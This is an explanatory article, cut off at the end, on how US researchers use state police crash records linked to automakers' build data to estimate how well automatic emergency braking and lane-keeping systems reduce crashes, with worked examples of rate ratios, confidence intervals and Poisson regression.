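# Do forward collision warning and lane-keeping systems reduce crashes? The evidence from US state crash records

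## What the systems do and how crash records can test them

Driver-assistance systems monitor the road with cameras or radar and warn the driver, brake or steer when a crash looks likely. Forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver to an imminent crash with the vehicle ahead, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes. Lane departure warning (LDW) alerts a driver whose car is drifting out of its lane, lane keeping assistance (LKA) steers briefly to stop the drift, and lane centering assistance (LCA) steers continuously to hold the car in the middle of the lane. To find out whether these systems prevent crashes, US researchers link police crash reports from many states to automakers' records of which systems each car was built with.

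Cars with automatic emergency braking, which usually comes with forward collision warning, run into the vehicle ahead about half as often as comparable cars without it. Cars with lane-keeping assistance have about 4 to 5% fewer crashes in which a single vehicle leaves the road, according to PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). A gap that small could come from other differences between the cars or their drivers.

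### Warning and braking for the vehicle ahead

*Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking* (Cicchino, 2018) describes how forward collision warning (FCW) works in General Motors (GM) cars of model years 2013 to 2015. When a camera, a radar unit or both detect a vehicle ahead, a green indicator lights up. It turns amber if the driver follows too closely. When a rear-end collision is imminent, a red display flashes, on the windshield in most of the cars, and the driver either hears eight beeps or feels five pulses from the seat. FCW only warns, so the driver still has to brake.

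With AEB, the car brakes by itself if the driver has not responded. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) counts two functions as part of a car's AEB capability. Crash imminent braking needs no action from the driver, while dynamic brake support adds braking force when the driver has pressed the pedal too weakly to avoid the collision.

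Sensor range and operating speeds differ between versions, so an average for "AEB" across automakers combines quite different systems. The GM cars that had FCW alone used a camera with a range of about 60 metres, and the warning worked only above 25 mph. The cars with AEB had radar, with or without a camera, a range of about 110 metres, and braking that worked even at very low speeds. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 70 mph covers 60 metres in just under two seconds and 110 metres in three and a half. Any comparison between the two groups of GM cars therefore reflects the different sensors as well as the difference between a warning and automatic braking. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) also includes a low-speed AEB system from Volvo that worked only up to 19 mph and gave no warning before it braked.

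FCW and AEB are meant to keep the car from striking the vehicle ahead, not to stop another driver from hitting it from behind. US police recorded almost 2.4 million rear-end crashes in 2016, about a third of all recorded crashes that year. When AEB fails to prevent a crash, it can still reduce the harm by slowing the car before impact. Drivers often don't report minor collisions, so a crash that AEB makes mild enough may be missing from police records, just as a prevented crash would be.

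The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road safety in the US, makes the same distinction for car buyers between technologies that warn and technologies that act. FCW and LDW depend on the driver noticing the alert, understanding it and reacting in time. AEB and LKA depend on this less, if at all. Evidence from reversing cars suggests that the difference matters. In an earlier study of GM vehicles that Cicchino cites, the combination of a rear camera and a parking sensor that warns the driver was associated with 42% fewer police-reported backing crashes. With automatic braking added, the reduction was 78%.

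### Keeping the car in its lane

Lane systems track the car's position with a camera. According to the insurer State Farm, LDW typically sounds an alert or vibrates when the car strays toward or across the lane markings without a turn signal. LKA adds a brief steering input, which the driver can override, and it needs clearly marked lanes. LCA steers continuously. Combined with adaptive cruise control, which controls speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead, LCA becomes partial driving automation, which the driver must still supervise constantly. The equipment data that PARTS used do not separate cars with this combination from cars with LCA alone, so its LCA estimate does not isolate the effect of partial automation.

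Unlike AEB, lane systems typically do not work at low speeds. The minimum speed varies by automaker, so PARTS gives no single threshold. It does warn against drawing strong conclusions from results on roads with speed limits under 25 mph, which include residential streets, school zones and alleys.

Lane-keeping systems are meant to prevent sideswipes, head-on collisions and departures from the road. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* notes that these crashes are rarer than rear-end crashes. Many of them do not begin with a drift. Of the 78,607 road departures analysed in PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), about a tenth happened on ice, frost, snow or slush, where a car can slide off the road even if the driver was holding the lane. LKA could do little about such a slide, but researchers still include the crash in the total against which they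 measure LKA's effect.

Drivers also switch these systems off. IIHS researchers checked nearly 2,400 vehicles that owners had brought to dealerships around Washington, D.C., for service, and found lane warning or prevention active in 87% of them, compared with 51% in a similar survey eight years earlier. The crash studies cannot account for this because they record only whether a car was built with a system, so a car whose owner disabled LDW on the first day still counts as equipped.

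### Who does the research

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a nonprofit research body, and Cicchino, who wrote the GM study, is its vice president for research. Its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), studies insurance data. Auto insurers and their associations fund both, according to IIHS's *Research areas*. HLDI's database covers roughly 85% of insured passenger vehicles in the US. It gives IIHS a record of how long each car was insured and some facts about the person on the policy, which most crash researchers lack.

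PARTS, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, began in 2018. Its members are NHTSA and, by 2026, eleven automakers. The US Department of Transportation pays the whole cost, as NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* states, and every participant has one vote in decisions that require consensus. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, holds and analyses the data. Automakers contribute records they would not share with one another, and in return PARTS publishes only pooled results, with at least three automakers in every vehicle class. Readers can therefore learn how well AEB works on average but cannot compare automakers' systems. The consensus rule gives the companies that sell the systems a say in which questions PARTS studies.

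The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) advises PARTS and also runs its own series of studies with GM, the eighth of which appeared in May 2026 (UMTRI, 2026). It drew on more than 700,000 police-reported crashes and found 57% fewer injury crashes with AEB and 14% fewer with lane keep assist, according to CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026). GM supplies data and also takes part in the research. *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Model Year 2013-2020* (2022) had five authors, three of whom worked for GM.

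These groups overlap. Carol Flannagan and Andrew Leslie of UMTRI and Susan Owen of GM worked on that 2022 study, and all three are also listed as contributors or advisers in the PARTS reports. Agreement between PARTS and UMTRI is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups would be. IIHS is more independent, with different funding and a different measure of how much the cars were on the road, but it also relied on GM to identify which cars had which systems.

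### Comparing cars without an experiment

Researchers in a drug trial assign the drug at random, so the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Car buyers, however, choose AEB as an option or choose a model on which it is standard. A randomized trial of AEB would also have to be very large, because crashes are rare for any one car. In Cicchino's data, GM cars with neither FCW nor AEB struck the vehicle ahead about six times per thousand insured vehicle years (one vehicle year is one car insured for one year). To observe a few hundred such crashes, researchers would have to assign tens of thousands of cars at random and track them over time.

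Police reports offer far larger numbers. PARTS uses records of 21.2 million crashes from 16 states. The reports also describe the circumstances of each crash, as IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* (2017) explains, so researchers can limit their counts to the type of crash a given system addresses. But the evidence is observational. Researchers compare cars that happen to differ in equipment, and those cars may differ in other ways too.

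In an invented example, cars without AEB have 100 rear-end striking crashes in 10,000 vehicle years, and cars with AEB have 50 in another 10,000. The vehicle years are the exposure, the amount of driving during which a crash could occur. Insured time is one measure of exposure, but miles are better where researchers can get them. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment* used the mileage of individual vehicles for the first time, in two vehicle classes.

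Crashes divided by exposure give the crash rate, here 10 per thousand vehicle years without AEB and 5 with it. The rate ratio is the second figure divided by the first:

rate ratio = (50 / 10,000) ÷ (100 / 10,000) = 0.5

Effectiveness is one minus the rate ratio, so it is 50% here. PARTS usually reports one minus an odds ratio, a related figure that it calculates from crash counts alone.

Even if nothing about the cars or the drivers changed, another year would not bring exactly 50 and 100 crashes again. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Researchers calculate a 95% interval by a procedure that would capture the true ratio in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study, provided that chance were the only source of error. For a ratio of two counts, the usual approximation starts from the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

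√(1/100 + 1/50) ≈ 0.17

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96, the factor for a 95% confidence interval, and undoing the logarithm gives about 1.4. Dividing and multiplying the ratio of 0.5 by 1.4 gives an interval from 0.36 to 0.70, or an effectiveness between 30% and 64%. Because the interval excludes 1, which would mean no difference, researchers call the result statistically significant.

With ten times as many crashes in each group, the interval would narrow to between 0.45 and 0.56. Small effects need much more data. If the true reduction were 5%, each group would need around 3,000 crashes for the interval to just exclude 1, which is one reason researchers had to wait for very large datasets before doing the lane-keeping studies.

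More data cannot remove confounding, which occurs when equipped and unequipped cars or their drivers differ in some way, other than the system, that also affects crash risk. Driver age could be one such difference. Among the GM cars, those whose main insured driver was in their fifties had a rate of rear-end striking crashes 48% lower than those whose main insured driver was under 25, with the other recorded factors held equal. If drivers in their fifties owned all the equipped cars in the invented example, and drivers under 25 owned all the others, almost the whole drop from 100 crashes to 50 would appear even if the brakes never engaged automatically.

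Researchers can adjust for age, which the insurance records contain, but not for unrecorded traits such as how closely a person tends to follow other cars. Cicchino warns that people who paid for the optional systems may differ from those who did not, and that this could bias the results in either direction, because careful drivers may be keener to buy AEB, but so may people who spend hours a day in heavy traffic. PARTS states that "current data and methods cannot identify causation."

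This matters more when the measured effect is small. Suppose buyers of equipped cars would have had 5% fewer crashes anyway. In the invented example, the 50 crashes should then be compared with 95, and effectiveness would fall from 50% to 47%. For a lane-keeping system with a measured effectiveness of 5%, it would fall to zero.

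## Linking police reports to vehicle equipment and choosing which crashes count

A police crash report usually identifies each car by its vehicle identification number (VIN), a 17-character code unique to that vehicle, but rarely states whether the car could brake or steer by itself. Researchers therefore link the reports to automakers' equipment records, then select the crashes that each system could have prevented. Random errors at either step make a system look less effective than it is.

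### The state crash files

Each US state records crashes on its own report form. Many states now send their records electronically to NHTSA, which combines them in one database. For its January 2025 study, PARTS used records from 15 states in this database: six in the Midwest (Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Minnesota, Ohio and Wisconsin), six in the South (Arkansas, Florida, Maryland, Tennessee, Texas and Virginia), and Connecticut, Nevada and Utah. UMTRI supplied records from a sixteenth state, Michigan, with the state police's permission. The files include every crash that police in those states reported. They cover 21.2 million crashes involving 36.8 million vehicles between January 2016 and September 2023, although some states' records start later (Texas's start in 2018, for example).

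PARTS left out available files from California, Illinois, Maine, Nebraska and Washington because they covered too few years or lacked fields that the analysis needed. The first PARTS study, *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, used data from 13 states and also left out Kansas for the same reasons.

California is not in the data, and half of the crashes that PARTS could link to a car's equipment happened in Florida or Texas. About 98% of the rear-end crashes happened on dry or wet roads, according to PARTS's 2026 report, so the overall estimates contain little information about crashes on snow and ice.

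Before pooling the files, analysts have to translate each state's codes into a common set. Most states record where a car was first hit as a position on a clock face, with 12 o'clock at the centre of the front. Others use phrases such as "right rear bumper", which PARTS converted to clock positions. NHTSA had already standardized some fields, including the worst injury in each crash, and MITRE did the same for others, such as the first event in the crash.

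Some differences between states remain after this work. Aukema and colleagues explain that one state may define an impaired driver as someone intoxicated by alcohol or illegal drugs, while another also counts prescription drugs and drowsiness. States also set different dollar thresholds for reporting crashes without injuries, so the same minor collision could be recorded in one state but not in another.

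### Why a VIN lookup is not enough

A VIN can be decoded without the car owner's help. NHTSA requires automakers to encode certain information in it, mainly so that the agency can trace cars with safety defects. Under NHTSA's *VIN Requirements (49 CFR Part 565)*, automakers must also give the agency the key to any code they create or change. The first eleven characters identify details such as the maker, vehicle type, model year and factory, and the last six are a serial number.

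Automakers do not have to encode every option in the VIN. Two cars of the same model, one with optional AEB and one without, may have VINs that differ only in the serial number and in a check digit calculated from the other characters. An ordinary lookup would show that AEB was available on both cars, but not which one had it. J.D. Power's *Your Insured Vehicle’s Birth Certificate* (2022) likewise says that VIN data can show what equipment is possible on a car, but only the automaker's build data can show what the factory installed.

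The problem has affected the insurers' own research. In most of its earlier studies of how common safety features are, HLDI counted a feature as present if it was standard or optional on a model, because it did not know what percentage of cars had the option. It later estimated that percentage from how often customers of some manufacturers chose each feature. Such an estimate helps to show how many cars on the road have AEB, but researchers studying crashes need to know which cars have it.

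Counting every car that could have had AEB as equipped would greatly understate the system's effect. Suppose 40% of a model's buyers chose AEB, and AEB halves rear-end striking crashes. Researchers who counted all cars of that model as equipped, and compared them with otherwise identical cars for which AEB was never available, would find a reduction of only 20%.

To avoid this, researchers ask the automakers which cars have the systems. For the study of GM cars, the company gave Cicchino the VINs of cars with and without each system. PARTS obtained build records for 98 million cars of model years 2015 to 2023 from all of its eleven members except Kia and Nissan. Each record lists the car's driver-assistance features, its build and sale dates, and whether it went to a fleet or a retail customer.

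PARTS included a model if it sold at least 5,000 units a year, offered at least one of the systems in at least one model year, and had a maximum loaded weight under 10,000 pounds. That left 168 models in ten size classes. The nine companies accounted for more than 80% of US sales of cars and light trucks in 2023. Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW and Mercedes-Benz do not belong to PARTS, so its results do not cover their systems.

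Automakers also market similar features under different names, and sometimes rename them. GM's Front Automatic Braking, for example, later became Forward Automatic Braking. MITRE worked with each company to match its names to common definitions, so that "AEB" would mean roughly the same function in every record.

PARTS had more trouble linking NHTSA's braking-test results, which did not contain VINs. It wanted to know whether cars that did well in the tests also avoided more crashes. The test results were available only by make, model and model year, sometimes with the trim or body type. Some models had no matching test record, possibly because the automaker had written the model's name differently in the two files. PARTS put those cars in a separate category and advises caution in interpreting the results for that category.

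### From 98 million cars to 2.1 million

MITRE matched the VINs in the crash files to those in the build records. Of the 36.8 million vehicles in the crash files, 7.7 million had a match, or about one in five. These totals count a car twice if it crashed twice. Most of the unmatched vehicles were probably older than model year 2015 or came from companies and models outside the study. A VIN would also fail to match if an officer copied it wrongly.

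Dividing the 7.7 million by the 98 million would not give a crash rate. Dealers sold the 98 million cars nationwide, but the crashes come from 16 states, and PARTS did not know how many of the cars were driven in those states or how far. It therefore measured exposure using crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind.

The linked crashes also involve more cars from earlier model years than from later ones. A 2015 model could appear in crashes from 2016 to 2023, but a 2023 model could appear only in crashes from 2022 or 2023. An average over the whole dataset therefore gives more weight to early versions of the systems than to those in new cars.

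PARTS describes 2.1 million of the linked vehicles as relevant to the systems it studied. This number appears to include the struck cars, which AEB was not expected to help. The January 2025 analyses cover about 0.8 million vehicles, of which 583,000 struck the vehicle ahead, 204,000 left the road and 17,000 hit a pedestrian or another person outside a vehicle. Adding the roughly one million struck cars gives about 1.8 million, and records with missing fields could make up the difference. The 2026 report uses the same crash data but counts only 581,307 system-relevant crashes. It excludes the struck cars and any crash missing a field used in its analysis.

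Such gaps are common in police data. In the first PARTS study, the researchers deleted about 10% of their records because of missing fields. The loss grows as an analysis needs more fields. The 2026 report required the number of lanes on the road, which the January 2025 study had not used, and its sample of rear-end striking crashes fell to about 495,000. Deleting records does not bias the estimate if the same proportion is deleted for equipped and unequipped cars within each type of crash, but it does make the estimate less precise.

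PARTS excluded most of the linked vehicles, about 5.6 million, because they had been turning left or right, reversing, or in a collision of more than two vehicles.

### Which crashes count

PARTS sorts crashes using a fixed set of conditions, and a record must meet all of them. The clock positions refer to the first point of contact on the car in question.

| Crash type | Vehicles in the crash | First contact or first event | Other conditions |
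|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end striking (for FCW and AEB) | Exactly two | Contact at 11, 12 or 1 o'clock | Front-to-rear collision; the car was not backing or parked |
| Rear-end struck (the control crash) | Exactly two | Contact at 5, 6 or 7 o'clock | Front-to-rear collision; the car was not backing or parked |
| Single-vehicle road departure (for LDW, LKA and LCA) | Exactly one | The car ran off the road, crossed the centreline or median, hit a fixed object or rolled over | The car was going straight, negotiating a curve, leaving its lane or running off the road |

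For a road departure, the event in the third column must be either the first event in the crash or the first harmful one.

The dataset for the AEB analysis contains about 983,000 struck cars but only 583,000 striking cars, even though an ordinary rear-end collision involves one of each. The counts can differ because the other car in the crash is often too old to be in the study or comes from a company that supplied no records. PARTS cars are newer than the average car on the road and more likely to have AEB, so they are struck more often than they strike another car.

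The condition about backing excludes crashes in which a driver reverses into the car behind. The reversing car has damage at the back and the other has damage at the front, just as if the other car had run into it. Without the condition, an analyst could count a stationary car as the striking vehicle and the crash as a failure of its AEB.

Limiting rear-end crashes to two vehicles avoids a similar error. In a chain collision, AEB may stop a car in time, only for a third car to push it into the one ahead. Aukema and colleagues excluded all crashes with more than two vehicles to reduce the risk of confusing striking and struck cars. Cicchino kept them and counted any car whose initial impact was at the front, wherever the other cars were hit. This yields more crashes, which mattered in a study with only 4,098 rear-end striking crashes, but it relies on the officer correctly identifying which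 impact came first. PARTS had enough crashes to exclude those with more than two vehicles, but its results therefore don't show how AEB performs in them.

The definition of a road departure is broader. It excludes cars that were turning when they left the road, since a lane system is not meant to interfere with a turn. But it would include crashes that LKA could do little to prevent, such as when a car slides on ice, a driver swerves to miss a deer and hits a tree, or a driver takes a bend so fast that the tyres lose their grip.

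### Why PARTS drops sideswipes

Lane-keeping systems should also prevent sideswipes, in which two cars scrape sides after one leaves its lane. PARTS considers these crashes relevant but does not analyse them, because the police data do not reliably identify which car left its lane. In a rear-end crash, the points of contact are enough to tell the striking car from the struck one, but in a sideswipe both cars are damaged along the side.

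If researchers counted both cars in a sideswipe, at least half of the cars they counted would have been keeping to their lane when the other car hit them. Suppose that exactly one car drifts in every sideswipe, and that LKA prevents 20% of the sideswipes that begin when its own car drifts. An equipped car would then have 20% fewer sideswipes as the drifting car but no fewer as the other car, so the reduction across both roles would be 10%.

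PARTS avoids this error by leaving out sideswipes, but its lane-keeping estimates apply only to single-vehicle crashes. They do not show whether LKA prevents crashes in which a drifting car hits another, including head-on collisions.

### How a loose definition shrinks the estimate

The same arithmetic applies whenever researchers count crashes that a system could not have prevented. Suppose a group of unequipped cars has 1,000 crashes of the chosen type. The system could in principle have helped in 600 of them. The other 400 match the chosen codes in the police report but had causes the system could not address.

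If the system prevents 20% of the crashes it can affect, an equipped group with the same exposure will have 480 of the first kind. It will still have all 400 of the second. The total is 880 instead of 1,000, so researchers will report an effectiveness of 12%:

measured effectiveness = share of counted crashes that are preventable in principle × effectiveness in those crashes

0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12

The formula assumes that the unpreventable crashes are equally frequent in both groups. If drivers of equipped cars also had fewer of these crashes, for example because they drove more cautiously on ice, the measured effect would be larger than 12%, and part of it would not be due to the system.

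Dilution probably affects lane keeping more than AEB. Nearly every rear-end striking crash involves a car approaching another from behind, the situation AEB is designed for, although some happen too fast for braking to prevent them. Road departures have many causes. If half of them began with a drift that LKA could correct, a measured reduction of 5% would mean that LKA prevented 10% of those. If only a fifth did, the same reduction would mean that LKA prevented 25% of them.

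Nobody can make this correction with police data alone, because the preventable share is unknown. The reports that PARTS used do not record whether the lane markings were visible, how fast the car was travelling or what the driver was trying to do. A stricter definition would rely on fields that are missing or doubtful, and it would leave fewer crashes to analyse. A small estimate could be the result of diluting a large effect, but a system that prevents nothing would also have a low measured effectiveness.

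The diluted figure, 12% in the example, is useful to a regulator who wants to know what share of road departures LKA would prevent if every car had it, because the 400 unpreventable crashes would still happen. An engineer needs the 20% figure to judge how well the steering works when a car drifts.

### Crashes that police never record

Police files omit some minor collisions because the damage falls below the threshold for a report. According to IIHS, insurers' collision claims include many of the crashes missing from police files. In older figures, more than half of the claims for passenger vehicles were for less than $3,000.

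Unreported crashes can bias a comparison when the reporting rate differs between cars with and without AEB. If police hear of 60% of rear-end crashes whether or not the striking car has AEB, the ratio between the two counts stays the same. But AEB changes how hard cars hit each other, so it can also change whether anyone calls the police.

AEB looks better at avoiding crashes than it is when it makes some crashes too mild to be reported. If police would have recorded 100 rear-end striking crashes without AEB, and AEB prevents 40 of them and makes another 10 so mild that the drivers leave without reporting them, police will record 50. Researchers would then report that AEB prevented 50% of the crashes, although it prevented 40%. The ten drivers still benefited from a milder crash, and 50% is a fair estimate of the reduction in crashes serious enough for a police report.

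Counts of injury crashes have the same ambiguity. PARTS acknowledges in its November 2025 study that it cannot tell how many injury crashes AEB prevented and how many AEB reduced to crashes without injury, and that different mixtures of the two could produce the same estimate.

Studies of police files may also err in the opposite direction and underestimate the benefit of AEB, because it could prevent many low-speed bumps that drivers would never have reported. Police data cannot show how large either error is. Insurance claims could help, because they include more of the minor crashes, but they usually lack the detail needed to tell which car struck which.

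More than 90% of the pedestrian and cyclist crashes in the PARTS database involved an injury. PARTS attributes this partly to the danger of such crashes and partly to underreporting of those without injuries, so it excludes the few injury-free crashes when it studies braking for pedestrians.

### Fields that police get wrong

Even when an officer fills in every field, some of the entries are guesses. Police, not doctors, assign the injury codes. They also have to judge whether a driver was distracted, usually after the crash and often from what the driver is willing to admit.

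IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) measured this undercount using data from Cambridge Mobile Telematics, whose technology runs in safe-driving apps that people join voluntarily. The apps detect crashes and record how the driver is using the phone. The researchers looked for police reports of the same crashes in four states between 2021 and 2024. Because police do not always record times and places precisely, the researchers accepted a match if the two records were within 15 minutes and one mile of each other. They matched 15,301 two-vehicle crashes and 1,543 single-vehicle crashes.

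In the 30 seconds before impact, the apps recorded phone use in 8% of the two-vehicle crashes and 7% of the single-vehicle crashes. Police had noted it in less than 1%. IIHS concludes that police reports undercount phone use by a factor of at least seven. The gap is much wider for some kinds of use. Drivers had tapped, swiped or otherwise handled their phones before 590 of the two-vehicle crashes, while police recorded this for 17. Even when both sources showed phone use, they seldom agreed on the kind, and they recorded the same activity in only three of the nearly 17,000 crashes.

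The app figures also have weaknesses. The totals include phones that were only unlocked, perhaps showing a map, and the researchers could not tell whether the driver was looking at the screen or whether the phone contributed to the crash. People who volunteer for a safe-driving app may also use their phones less than other drivers. But counting only calls and phone handling leaves a gap nearly as large, so passive use cannot explain most of it.

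PARTS adjusts its AEB estimates for driver distraction, among other factors. But if drivers of equipped cars use their phones more or less than other drivers, adjusting for a distraction field that misses most phone use cannot remove the difference. PARTS also found no sign that AEB's effectiveness depends on whether the driver was distracted, but many of the drivers recorded as attentive were probably on their phones, which could easily have hidden a real difference.

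The fields that define the crash types are probably more reliable, because an officer can count the vehicles and see which end of a car was crushed without relying on what the driver says. The phone study is therefore a stronger reason to doubt adjustments for driver behaviour than to doubt the classification of rear-end crashes.

### Who can check the results

Outside researchers can obtain some of the data PARTS used. Cicchino, for example, gathered crash files with VINs from 23 states for the GM study. The build records are much harder to get because each automaker decides who may see its own.

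PARTS got companies to contribute data by restricting access to it. Legal agreements specify how the data may be used, and MITRE keeps the pooled records where no partner, including NHTSA, can view them. A company can therefore contribute without giving NHTSA, its regulator, a ranking of manufacturers.

The rule that no result may be traceable to one manufacturer also affects the analysis. PARTS started from the vehicle classes used by IIHS and HLDI but changed some of them, partly so that each would contain enough models. Its injury study compared three periods of model years for AEB but only two for lane keeping, partly because narrower groups could have revealed which companies were in them. The study therefore reports less detail about changes over time than the records could provide.

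The greatest drawback is that an average can hide large differences between products. If half the equipped cars had a system that prevented 70% of rear-end striking crashes and the other half had one that prevented 28%, the average would be 49%, the figure PARTS reports for AEB. A car buyer would want to know which cars had the more effective system, and so would a regulator deciding whether to demand improvements.

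Outsiders also cannot rerun the study to test whether the estimate changes under another definition of a road departure, or check whether feature names were matched correctly. They have to trust MITRE's work and the partners' review of it.

Without the restrictions, however, the dataset might not exist. The alternative would be studies of one willing manufacturer at a time, like Cicchino's of GM, which can name the brand but cover far fewer crashes. Cicchino's 2017 study did compare several named automakers, using crash records from 22 states and models on which the systems were optional. Such studies cannot replace a reanalysis of the PARTS records, but they test the main result without relying on MITRE's data processing. That is a reasonable check on whether AEB works on average. The lack of outside access is a more serious weakness for lane keeping, because studying it requires the larger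 dataset.

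## Comparing crash rates per insured vehicle year

In a 2017 study, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS counted rear-end striking crashes in 22 states between 2010 and 2014 and divided them by insured vehicle years, a measure from insurance records of how much the cars were on the road. Cars with FCW and AEB struck the vehicle ahead 50% less often than comparable cars without either system, and cars with FCW alone did so 27% less often. Both figures still appear in IIHS's current research summary, *Advanced driver assistance*.

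### The same model with and without the option

Automakers mostly sold FCW and AEB as options in those years, so Cicchino could compare cars of the same model with and without them. Comparing all equipped cars with all unequipped cars would have mixed the systems' effect with differences between models in weight, brakes and typical owner. According to IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016), she identified equipped cars by trim level or, in some cases, from VIN lists that manufacturers supplied.

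The cars with FCW alone came from Fiat Chrysler, Honda, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo. Those with both FCW and AEB came from Acura, Mercedes-Benz, Subaru and Volvo.

Volvo fitted City Safety, its low-speed AEB, as standard to the S60 car and the XC60 SUV, so there were no unequipped ones of the same model year to compare them with. Cicchino compared them with other makers' midsize luxury cars and SUVs instead. This is weaker evidence, because any other difference between Volvos and their rivals, or between their buyers, could be mistaken for an effect of the braking. A Swedish study that Cicchino cites compared Volvos with and without low-speed AEB, and found 27% fewer rear-end crashes among those with it. Her comparison with other makes found 43% fewer. Swedish roads or the Swedish researchers' use of insurance claims may account for some of the gap, but some of it could also be due to differences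 between makes.

### How the regression works

Buyers who pay for AEB may be older than other buyers of the same model, or live in quieter places. To adjust for such differences, Cicchino used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of rare events. It estimates how much each factor changes the crash rate when the other factors in the model stay the same. Her 2018 study of GM cars used the same method and includes the fitted coefficients, so its numbers can illustrate the steps. In simplified form, the model is:

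log(expected crashes) = log(insured time) + b₀ + b₁ × FCW alone + b₂ × FCW with AEB + control variables

"FCW alone" is 1 for a car with only the warning and 0 for any other car, and "FCW with AEB" works the same way. Insured time enters as an offset, which means that the model does not estimate a coefficient for it but fixes the coefficient at 1. Twice as much insured time therefore always gives twice as many expected crashes. Moving the offset to the left side turns the equation into one for the crash rate:

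log(expected crashes ÷ insured time) = b₀ + b₁ × FCW alone + b₂ × FCW with AEB + control variables

For a car with AEB, the model adds b₂ to the logarithm of the rate. Adding to a logarithm is the same as multiplying the original number, so AEB multiplies the crash rate by e raised to the power b₂. In the GM study, b₂ was −0.5695:

e^(−0.5695) = 0.57

1 − 0.57 = 0.43

GM cars with AEB had 43% fewer rear-end striking crashes than the same models with neither system. The coefficient for FCW alone was −0.1807, which gives a rate ratio of 0.83, or a 17% reduction. Unequipped cars had about 59 such crashes per 10,000 insured vehicle years. At that rate, the regression would predict about 50 for similar cars with FCW alone and 34 for similar cars with AEB.

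The control variables work the same way. Each has its own coefficient, which the analyst can turn into a percentage.

| Control variable | Why it is in the model | Difference in rear-end striking rate, GM study |
|---|---|---|
| Model and model year | Designs change from one model or year to the next | Not published |
| State and calendar year | Traffic, weather and crash reporting vary | State effects not published |
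| Registered vehicles per square mile in the home ZIP code | Dense traffic offers more cars to hit | 44% lower in the emptiest areas than in the densest |
| Driver's age | Crash risk and amount of driving change with age | 67% lower at 70 and over than under 25 |
| Driver's gender | Men and women may drive differently | 1% higher for women, well within chance |
| Driver's marital status | It may go with driving habits | 20% lower for married drivers |
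| Insurance risk level | Insurers class some drivers as riskier | 52% higher for nonstandard risks |
| Optional headlights | Better lights could prevent crashes in the dark | 1 to 11% lower, none statistically significant |

The driver listed in these records is the "rated driver" on the insurance policy, who was not necessarily driving when the crash happened. IIHS's *Crashes avoided* (2016) describes the rated driver as typically the household member whom the insurer considers the greatest risk, usually the teenager if there is one. A car that a parent drives to work every day may therefore count as a teenager's car, so the adjustment for age is only approximate.

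Before adjustment, GM cars with AEB had 51% fewer rear-end striking crashes per insured vehicle year than cars with neither system, and cars with FCW alone had 29% fewer. After adjustment, the reductions were 43% and 17%. The differences Cicchino could measure thus accounted for about two-fifths of FCW's apparent benefit. Unmeasured differences might account for some of the rest, or might hide part of the true effect.

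The model assumes that AEB cuts the crash rate by the same proportion for every driver and in every place, so 43% is an average. A basic Poisson model also assumes that crash counts scatter around their expected values no more than independent random events would. Real counts scatter more, partly because drivers differ in ways that no insurance record captures. Cicchino estimated the excess and widened her confidence intervals by about half to allow for it. The 95% interval for AEB runs from 25 to 57%, and the interval for FCW alone from 4 to 28%. (The summary table in the study puts the lower limit for AEB at 22%, but only the 25% in its appendix fits the coefficient.)

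### Results for crashes and injuries

The 2017 study covered three kinds of system and included a separate analysis of crashes that injured someone. "Injury in another vehicle" leaves out crashes that hurt only people in the striking car.

| System | All rear-end striking crashes | With any injury | With injury in another vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCW alone | 27% fewer | 20% fewer | 18% fewer |
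| Low-speed AEB | 43% fewer | 45% fewer | 44% fewer |
| FCW with AEB | 50% fewer | 56% fewer | 59% fewer |

All of these reductions were statistically significant except the 18% for FCW alone, which was only marginally so.

If AEB slows a car before impact, the crashes that still happen should hurt fewer people, so injury crashes should fall by more than crashes in general. With AEB, 44% of injury crashes remained, compared with 50% of all crashes, so a remaining crash was about 12% less likely to involve an injury. For FCW alone, the same calculation makes a remaining crash about 10% more likely to involve an injury. There is no obvious reason why a warning would have that effect, and in the GM study FCW reduced injury crashes by more than all crashes (30% versus 17%). The difference is most likely due to chance, since injury crashes are much less common. The GM study had 1,153 injury crashes,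 and only 56 of those involved cars with AEB.

City Safety, Volvo's low-speed AEB system, worked only up to 19 mph in the cars studied, so its benefit should have been largest on slow streets. IIHS reports a reduction of 39% on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, 54% where the limit was 40 or 45 mph, and 25% where it was 50 mph or more. Cicchino suggests that cars often travel well below the limit on the faster roads, because roads with limits of 40 to 45 mph tend to have many traffic lights and those with higher limits have congestion. That is plausible, but the system would also appear to have some benefit on fast roads if Volvo drivers were more careful than the owners of the other luxury cars. Comparing roads by speed limit alone cannot separate the two explanations.

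Few owners seem to have turned front crash prevention off. IIHS researchers found FCW switched on in 183 of 184 Hondas that owners had brought in for service. Zuby, Aylor and colleagues (2018) reported in *Advanced Driver Assistance Technology*, a presentation to insurance actuaries, that the systems were on in 93% of 659 cars from five brands, with Chevrolet lowest at 87%. Counting every car built with the system as equipped, even if the owner has turned it off, therefore does little to dilute the estimates for FCW and AEB.

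The cars studied are now old, but the 50% figure is still close to estimates for newer ones. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* reports that AEB was 46% effective in model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% effective in 2021 to 2023.

### Why the January 2016 figures were lower

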